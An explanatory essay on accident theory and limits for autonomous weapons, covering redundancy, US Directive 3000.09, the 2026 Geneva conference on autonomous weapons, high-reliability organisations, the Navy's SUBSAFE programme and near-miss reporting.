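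Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied pauses in individual US shares in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* They found that traders behaved differently when a pause was approaching, and that pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and help the market find a new price. But after trading resumed, prices moved more and the gap between buyers' and sellers' offered prices widened.

The incentive is therefore real, but its strength depends on the design. In China, only two percentage points separated the halt from a closure for the rest of the day. In the United States, six points separate the first 15-minute halt from another of the same length, so a seller who misses the chance to sell loses much less.

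Time limits on weapons could create a similar incentive. A commander whose drones will deactivate at 6:00 may approve a doubtful attack at 5:55. A weapon trained with rewards for successful attacks might also learn to be less selective as its time runs out.

### When a backup causes the accident

UNIDIR warns against relying on a second limit as a backup for the first, and lists redundancy among the causes of accidents. It reproduces a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which optimists hold that duplication can make "a reliable system out of unreliable parts". Pessimists reply that extra parts make a system harder to understand and create more interactions, and that people take more risks when they think a backup will save them.

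Safety measures can themselves cause failures. In 1966, part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant. The piece came from plates that engineers had added late in construction as an extra safety measure. Amazon's three Enactors are another example, because a single Enactor could not have deleted a plan that was in use.

A backup can help at first and then become a danger. For example, suppose a safety device fails 1 in 100 times it is needed, copies of it fail independently, and each copy has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an accident itself.

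| Copies | All copies fail | A copy causes an accident | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 0.05% | about 1.05% |
| **2** | 0.01% | 0.10% | about 0.11% |
| **3** | 0.0001% | 0.15% | about 0.15% |
| **4** | 0.000001% | 0.20% | about 0.20% |

The second copy removes most of the risk, but each additional copy increases it. If the copies shared a flaw, even the second would reduce the risk by less.

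The effect of duplicating a part also depends on whether each copy can trigger an action alone. For example, an air defence battery might have two independent sensors, each of which mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile 1 per cent of the time and misses a real missile 10 per cent of the time. If the battery fires when either sensor reports a missile, it misses only 1 per cent of missiles but fires at about 2 per cent of friendly aircraft. If both sensors have to agree, it fires at only 0.01 per cent of friendly aircraft but misses 19 per cent of missiles. A designer who adds the second sensor as a backup therefore has to specify which kind of mistake it is meant to prevent.

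UNIDIR's own example, accidents in which an autopilot worked correctly but the pilots misunderstood it, is weaker. Those accidents are good evidence that automation can confuse people, but an autopilot does most of the flying, so it is not a backup. UNIDIR is more persuasive about people as backups. Diplomats have discussed human operators as a backup for autonomous weapons, and autonomy as a backup for human judgement. An operator makes a poor backup when the machine acts without being told to, gives little feedback and behaves in ways the operator has not learned to expect.

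Redundancy is safest when the backup does nothing until someone needs it, shares no parts with the original and can only stop things. A skydiver's reserve parachute comes close. So does a rule on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Under a protocol amended in 1996, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A second mechanism, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the battery may fail to run down in one case out of a hundred:

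0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

A flat battery cannot misread a situation or interfere with the first mechanism, so this backup adds almost no complexity.

### Limits on an autonomous weapon

The same kinds of limits can apply to weapons, but an enemy may try to defeat the limits, and the radio link may fail even without enemy interference.

| Limit on the weapon | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| **Area in which it may attack** | False satellite signals give the weapon a wrong position, or civilians enter the area |
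| **Time during which it may attack** | An enemy waits for the time to run out |
| **Types of target** | Decoys or disguises mislead the sensors, or the software misclassifies an object by itself |
| **Number of attacks** | An enemy uses up the allowance with decoys |
| **Self-deactivation** | The mechanism breaks, or takes its time or position from a false signal |
| **Command to abort** | Jamming or radio silence keeps the command from arriving |

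A cap on the number of attacks is hardest to get around when it is physical. A drone with two missiles cannot make a third attack, whatever an enemy does to its software. A time limit set by a clock inside the weapon is nearly as good, provided the weapon does not reset the clock from satellite signals. An enemy can still make the weapon less useful by waiting or sending decoys, but cannot make it exceed either limit.

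Limits on the type of target protect much less against misidentification. Patriot's restriction to missiles did not save the Tornado, because the restriction relied on the same classification that had gone wrong. Restricting a weapon to warships or radars can still help, because fewer civilian objects resemble them than resemble a truck or a person with a rifle.

An area limit helps most where commanders know what is inside it. Ten square kilometres of open sea may contain no civilians for an hour, while the people at a road junction can change in minutes. The limit also depends on the weapon's navigation system tracking its position accurately. A system that works without satellites avoids false signals but gradually becomes less accurate, so designers would need to leave a margin inside the boundary that grows with the length of the flight.

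The ability to abort is probably the first limit people think of, and it is one of the easiest to lose. A commander may even give it up deliberately. UNIDIR points out that a commander planning a surprise attack may value radio silence more than an operator's ability to watch the weapon and shut it down.

Designers can make a weapon stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Suppose a drone attacks every two minutes and needs new permission every six. After losing contact, it could make three more attacks at most. Jamming would then end the attacks, whereas it would block an ordinary stop command. This extends the logic of Scharre's fail-safe setting. But an enemy with a good jammer could switch off the whole fleet. Militaries that want autonomy because they expect jamming are unlikely to accept that risk for every weapon, so physical caps on ammunition and endurance matter more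 for weapons without this safeguard.

### The US directive

The main US policy on such limits is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define that phrase. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

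The directive requires training and testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. It must also show its status clearly, including which actions the operator has to take and which it will take itself. That requirement addresses the confusion Hawley described in the loss of the F/A-18. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks, so a commander could intend an attack over a very large area and still comply.

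Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the software, mission, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Weapons that people supervise are exempt if they target only objects and defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks too fast or numerous to handle by hand. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles appears to qualify. The exemption therefore covers the setting in which Patriot hit two friendly aircraft, though it is understandable because there is little time to wait for approval during such attacks. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

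On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research organisation CSIS, this put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the update was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

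The memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It seeks to prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect soldiers from losing a tool during a war, but a company that discovered a dangerous flaw would need approval before switching off every copy.

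Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, warning that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would restrict US access to its bases. To do this, the adversary would only need to find an input that the testers had missed.

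*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a revision to US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. In the terms used here, that is a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be true alongside the revision, which is about future operations.

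Congress may turn some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. The draft's chances of passing were uncertain, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The office that would check whether the weapons work as expected also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

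### The Geneva conference of November 2026

National rules bind only the country that makes them, and its government can change them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before the convention's Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

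Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Supporters fear that militaries will come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist.

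Russia and the United States opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, according to press reports. Governments that take this position argue that the existing law of war already applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Another reason, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, is that the leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to build them. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

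The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The Turkish news site Anews reported that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend its legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

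The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to Anews. It regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a 2021 position, it defined unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons and deactivate them in time.

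A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply, because testing can't prove that a weapon will never surprise its operators. States would have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, and their militaries would probably judge their own weapons. Limits on the number of missiles or a drone's fuel capacity are more practical, because an inspector can check them without knowing how the software works. But a limit that exists only in the software could disappear with the next update.

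Countries could also negotiate through the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a majority vote, so no single country could block them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is many more than the campaign's 98, partly because an instrument need not be binding. A treaty made through the Assembly would bind only the countries that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

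## Whether careful organisations can keep such accidents rare

Limits on a machine work only if people maintain them and notice when they fail. Perrow thought that even very careful people could not prevent accidents in a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to prevent them. They called these high-reliability organisations and started with an electricity grid, US air traffic control and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers.

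### Practices on a carrier's flight deck

Aircraft take off and land on a carrier at short intervals, on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. The crew are mostly young, and almost all are replaced about every forty months. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe several habits they thought kept this work safe.

The Navy is formally a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop flights immediately if something looks dangerous. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. People of different ranks also argue a lot when planning the next day's flights. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, because the same ship uses both at different times.

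Training is continuous, and a typical mid-ranking officer is learning his own job, teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post all at once. Written procedures mostly record past mistakes, so they cover what to avoid but not how to run the whole ship smoothly. People learn that at sea, often from chief petty officers who have spent years in one specialty on several ships. Rochlin and his colleagues expected the constant turnover to be a weakness, but concluded that it also helped, since newcomers question routines that a settled crew would take for granted.

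The crews are cautious about new equipment. Operators of advanced radars logged data with grease pencils, and sailors set and checked by hand the cables that stop landing aircraft. At least three people control the cable settings.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later summarised such practices as five habits. People in these organisations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide.

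The carrier study includes one rough test of whether the habits matter. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training before deployment, and the crew had to finish the training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. They succeeded, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. This supports the view that training keeps accidents rare, and shows how quickly a budget cut can weaken that training. Roberts later cautioned in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, and that these parts did not necessarily represent the whole.

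### Sagan's history of nuclear close calls

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. This looked like a difficult case for Perrow because the military had put great effort into safety and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. But Sagan found many close calls in the records, including several from the Cuban Missile Crisis.

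On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

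In another case, a safeguard created the danger. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a broken communications link. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Sagan pointed out that if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, which was what they expected to see in an attack.

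Sagan also explained why the military did not learn more from such events. Commands had reputations to protect, people who reported a mistake risked blame, and secrecy kept one unit's experience from reaching another. He showed that some members of an organisation may have good reasons to hide its mistakes, whereas high-reliability researchers had assumed that an organisation would try to find them.

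As Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), a reader could take the near misses in his evidence as proof of either luck or strong defences. The officer on the runway, for example, prevented the accident, but nobody had planned for him to do so. The absence of an accidental explosion does not settle the matter either. By the rule of three, about 80 years without one puts the upper limit on the yearly rate at roughly 1 in 27, which is far too high to be reassuring.

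### Problems with both theories

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory explains only a small class of accidents and that its main terms are too vague to measure. Perrow had acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, where he admitted that he might have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because they had accidents. If he did, it would be circular to use his classification of those systems to explain their accidents.

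Leveson and colleagues add that the chart is a poor guide to which systems have accidents. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash. Mining is lower on the chart but has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants as accident-prone manufacturing, but this example is weaker because Perrow treated chemical plants as complex. A more basic objection is that he classified whole industries, although engineers can design two reactors with very different amounts of slack. Engineers can also make a system safer without adding backups, for example by replacing a toxic material or separating two processes.

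Critics of the high-reliability research object that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then described what those organisations did, which cannot show that the practices caused the records. Air traffic control may be safe largely because its sectors and separation rules keep it loosely coupled. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, because they can delay or divert flights.

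This also explains why a carrier can safely let a junior sailor stop a landing. There is usually little other traffic nearby, so an aircraft that climbs away is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, a sailor who stops an air defence battery from firing may save a friendly aircraft or let a missile through, and he needs information from outside the battery to know which.

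The two sides disagree about how stable carriers are. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in some 75 years, most of them slow. Rochlin and his colleagues stress how much crews had to relearn after 1946, when jets, angled decks and new landing systems arrived. Both descriptions may be fair, but those changes took years, while a software update can change how a weapon behaves overnight. Carrier crews also had the time and money for months of practice, and their main goal in peacetime was to launch and land aircraft safely, a goal that has to compete with others in a war.

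### The submarine safety programme

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a much longer record. It began after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress, gives the Navy's view of what probably happened. A pipe joint failed and seawater entered the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the air pipes that the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks.

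The sequence resembles one of Perrow's system accidents, but there had been a warning. Before the dive, a shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 similar joints and found 14 per cent substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The cause is still uncertain. Cox (2018), in *H-019-3*, a Navy history of submarine accidents, notes that some acoustic experts doubt the flooding came first, because recordings of the sinking did not pick up the noise a leak at that depth should have made.

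The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or bring it back to the surface. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Workers sign a record of each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is. One office sets the technical standards, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits the work, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot relax the standards.

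The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only one, the Scorpion, which was not certified, in 1968. Sullivan testified in 2003 that no certified submarine had ever been lost. The Navy's shipbuilding command repeated this in April 2025 (NAVSEA, 2025), and a Navy shipyard did so a year later (DVIDS, 2026).

The change looks too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE did not cause all of it. Lloyd's NASA presentation *SUBSAFE* (2006) names the 16 submarines, and Cox describes how each one sank.

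| How the submarine sank, 1915–1963 | Number |
|---|---|
| Collision, ramming or grounding | 8 |
| Flooding, or a failure on a deep test dive | 5 |
| Unknown | 2 |
| Battery fire and explosion | 1 |

Half of the losses were collisions or groundings, which better joints would not have prevented. Two of these were in 1942, when Allied ships rammed submarines they mistook for German ones. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, so the rate had fallen well before SUBSAFE began. Of those three, only the Thresher is thought to have sunk because of flooding that started on board.

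One such loss in about 18 years would lead us to expect 3.5 more in the 63 years since:

63 ÷ 18 = 3.5

If losses happened at random at that rate, the chance of having none would be about 3 per cent. This suggests a real improvement, but a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain, and the size of the fleet has changed too.

Newer technology alone does not explain the difference. By Cox's account, at least seven Soviet or Russian submarines sank in service between 1968 and 2000. But fires or explosions sank four of them, and SUBSAFE does not cover those hazards, so the US Navy's better record must also owe something to luck or to other practices, such as how it handles reactors, weapons and fires.

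The clearest evidence for SUBSAFE may be that the submarine San Francisco survived hitting an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005. The collision killed one sailor and badly damaged the bow, but the submarine reached the surface. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), from a submarine builder, credits robust design and good workmanship for this and two other survivals. The builder is praising its own work, but surviving a collision does depend on the things SUBSAFE checks.

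A record of lost submarines also leaves out deaths in accidents that the submarine survived. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing-school ship during a demonstration, killing nine people. Crew members did not question their captain, and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) described the submarine as going from high to low reliability within hours. Lieutenant Alana Davis writes in *Tag, You're It* that a sailor on the submarine Helena died in 2024 after touching a live electrical panel that others had returned to service incorrectly.

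SUBSAFE has also needed correction. In 1969 the Navy considered letting one submarine go an extra year before its overhaul, but inspections gave surprisingly poor results, so it added regular checks. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy found both problems through inspections, before they had caused the loss of a submarine.

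This record counts against the strongest form of Perrow's claim. Submarines are complex and leave little time for recovery, yet careful work appears to have made one kind of disaster very rare. The Navy could prevent bad joints, so it did not have to predict every sequence of events that one might start. But it knew what it was trying to prevent, and a good weld stays good for years. Certifying a weapon's software is harder, since an update may change what inspectors approved. Even so, the Navy set up a separate safety programme for its submarines' computerised steering before any accident forced it to, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

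### Decisions made years before the accident

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers mostly studied people running existing systems. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding looks for the causes of military accidents in how governments buy software. US military projects have typically followed a "waterfall" method, in which officials first settle the requirements and a contractor then designs and writes the program. The people who will use it see it only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

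Ding argues that flaws in software development lead to accidents in three ways. The program may have confusing controls, its designers may not know how people will use it, and users may discover problems too late for them to be fixed. For example, in the 1991 Gulf War a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the system's clock became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the system on for so long.

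Three of Ding's four main cases are accidents. While the Vincennes's Aegis system was being developed in the 1970s, the engineer Matt Jaffe argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew got wrong in 1988. His managers refused, although he had used earlier systems in combat. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the designers only once, for a few hours. Another possible explanation for the crew's mistake is that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing, so a crew member who asked about the old number got the wrong aircraft's altitude. That would be a hidden interaction of the kind Perrow described, although a simple alert could have warned the crew.

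Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. The Tornado case therefore fits Ding's theory well. He accepts that the false track before the loss of the F/A-18 is closer to Perrow's theory.

The third accident was the collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering, and crew members became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system, and in a later survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The captain had got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions. This workaround made things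 worse, although high-reliability researchers tend to praise experienced people who work around bad procedures. Exhaustion and poor training among the crew also contributed to the accident.

Ding's last case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which works closely with users. When the software had trouble handling the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

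These cases show that designers and buyers can create the conditions for an accident decades before it happens, and that investigators may overlook this. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. But the cases cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the accident rate, because most US military software came from the same method, including programs that never killed anyone by mistake. All four cases are American, and the one success was a planning tool used in a single operation, where an error would have been much less dangerous than a wrongly fired missile.

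Ding's explanation also overlaps with the older ones. Perrow put design first in his list of things that go wrong, and listening to junior staff is a high-reliability practice whether they work on a flight deck or test a new display. Frequent updates carry their own risk, as Knight Capital discovered, so organisations that involve users early still need to test each new version.

### Learning from near misses

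A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can reveal interactions that tests do not, because they happen in real use, where tired crews, odd weather and modified equipment can combine in ways nobody thought to test.

They are also much more common than accidents. Suppose an accident needs three independent faults at once, and each is present in 1 of every 100 operations. All three will coincide once in a million operations. Exactly two of them will coincide in

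3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0003

of operations, or about 300 in a million. An organisation that carries out 100,000 operations a year would have one accident a decade but about 30 near misses a year. Even if staff reported only one in ten, investigators would have about three chances a year to find the dangerous combination.

Airlines learned the value of sharing such reports after a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential national reporting system. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that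 can punish them. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

A report is useful only if someone with the power to change something investigates it. A speaker quoted by NAVSEA said of near misses, "you have to actually pick them apart and find the rest". The manufacturer did not pass on the warning from Davis-Besse, for example.

### Secrecy, rivalry and haste

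Militaries find it harder than airlines do to keep accidents rare. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that a technological lead does not necessarily make a country safer. He warned that militaries racing to adopt powerful, complex technologies should expect accidents and unintended effects, which may also harm other countries. He wanted governments to give these risks more attention and to discuss them with opponents as well as allies.

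Secrecy limits who can learn from a near miss. A government has good reason to keep a report on a missile battery's errors from its enemies, but the same restriction may keep the report from engineers working on another weapon with the same flaw. Secrecy can also protect careers. Ding writes that accident boards tend to avoid examining a system's design because their officers do not want to implicate senior officials.

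Rivalry makes delay look dangerous. A commander who reports a near miss may lose the use of a weapon while engineers investigate, and a government that pauses a programme may fear that its rival will not. The resulting rush leaves less time for training, maintenance and following up reports.

Recent US Navy figures give some support to the concern about haste. Major aviation accidents rose from 8 in the 2024 fiscal year to 14 in 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026) reports 16 in 2026, with both aviation and ship accidents at their highest in a decade. In February 2026 the destroyer Truxtun, which the Navy had recently sent back to sea after little time at home, hit a supply ship. The head of the Navy has warned that the pace of deployments is wearing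 out sailors and equipment.

However, these numbers are small. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least as wide as the one between 8 and 14 would appear by chance nearly three times in ten. Bradley Martin, a RAND researcher and retired Navy captain, told Task & Purpose that a busier force has more accidents partly because it has more chances to have them, but that long deployments and worn equipment also contribute. Ship accidents fell from nine to five in 2025, despite the fighting in the Red Sea, then rose to 11 in 2026. The safety command's 2026 report gives no root cause. The figures also don't show how many near misses crews reported, and they don't cover autonomous weapons.

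SUBSAFE suggests that organisations can learn despite secrecy and pressure. Submarines are among the Navy's most secret equipment, but SUBSAFE's auditors share improvements across the whole submarine fleet, and they do not answer to the people responsible for the schedule. The pressure continues. *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a Navy shipbuilding office reminded its staff that SUBSAFE's standards still applied as they worked to "support the pace needed".

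Autonomous weapons have no comparable programme with a long track record. The Senate committee's draft law would at least require a log of their failures and near misses. The log's value would depend partly on whether engineers and crews outside the weapons programme concerned could read it.
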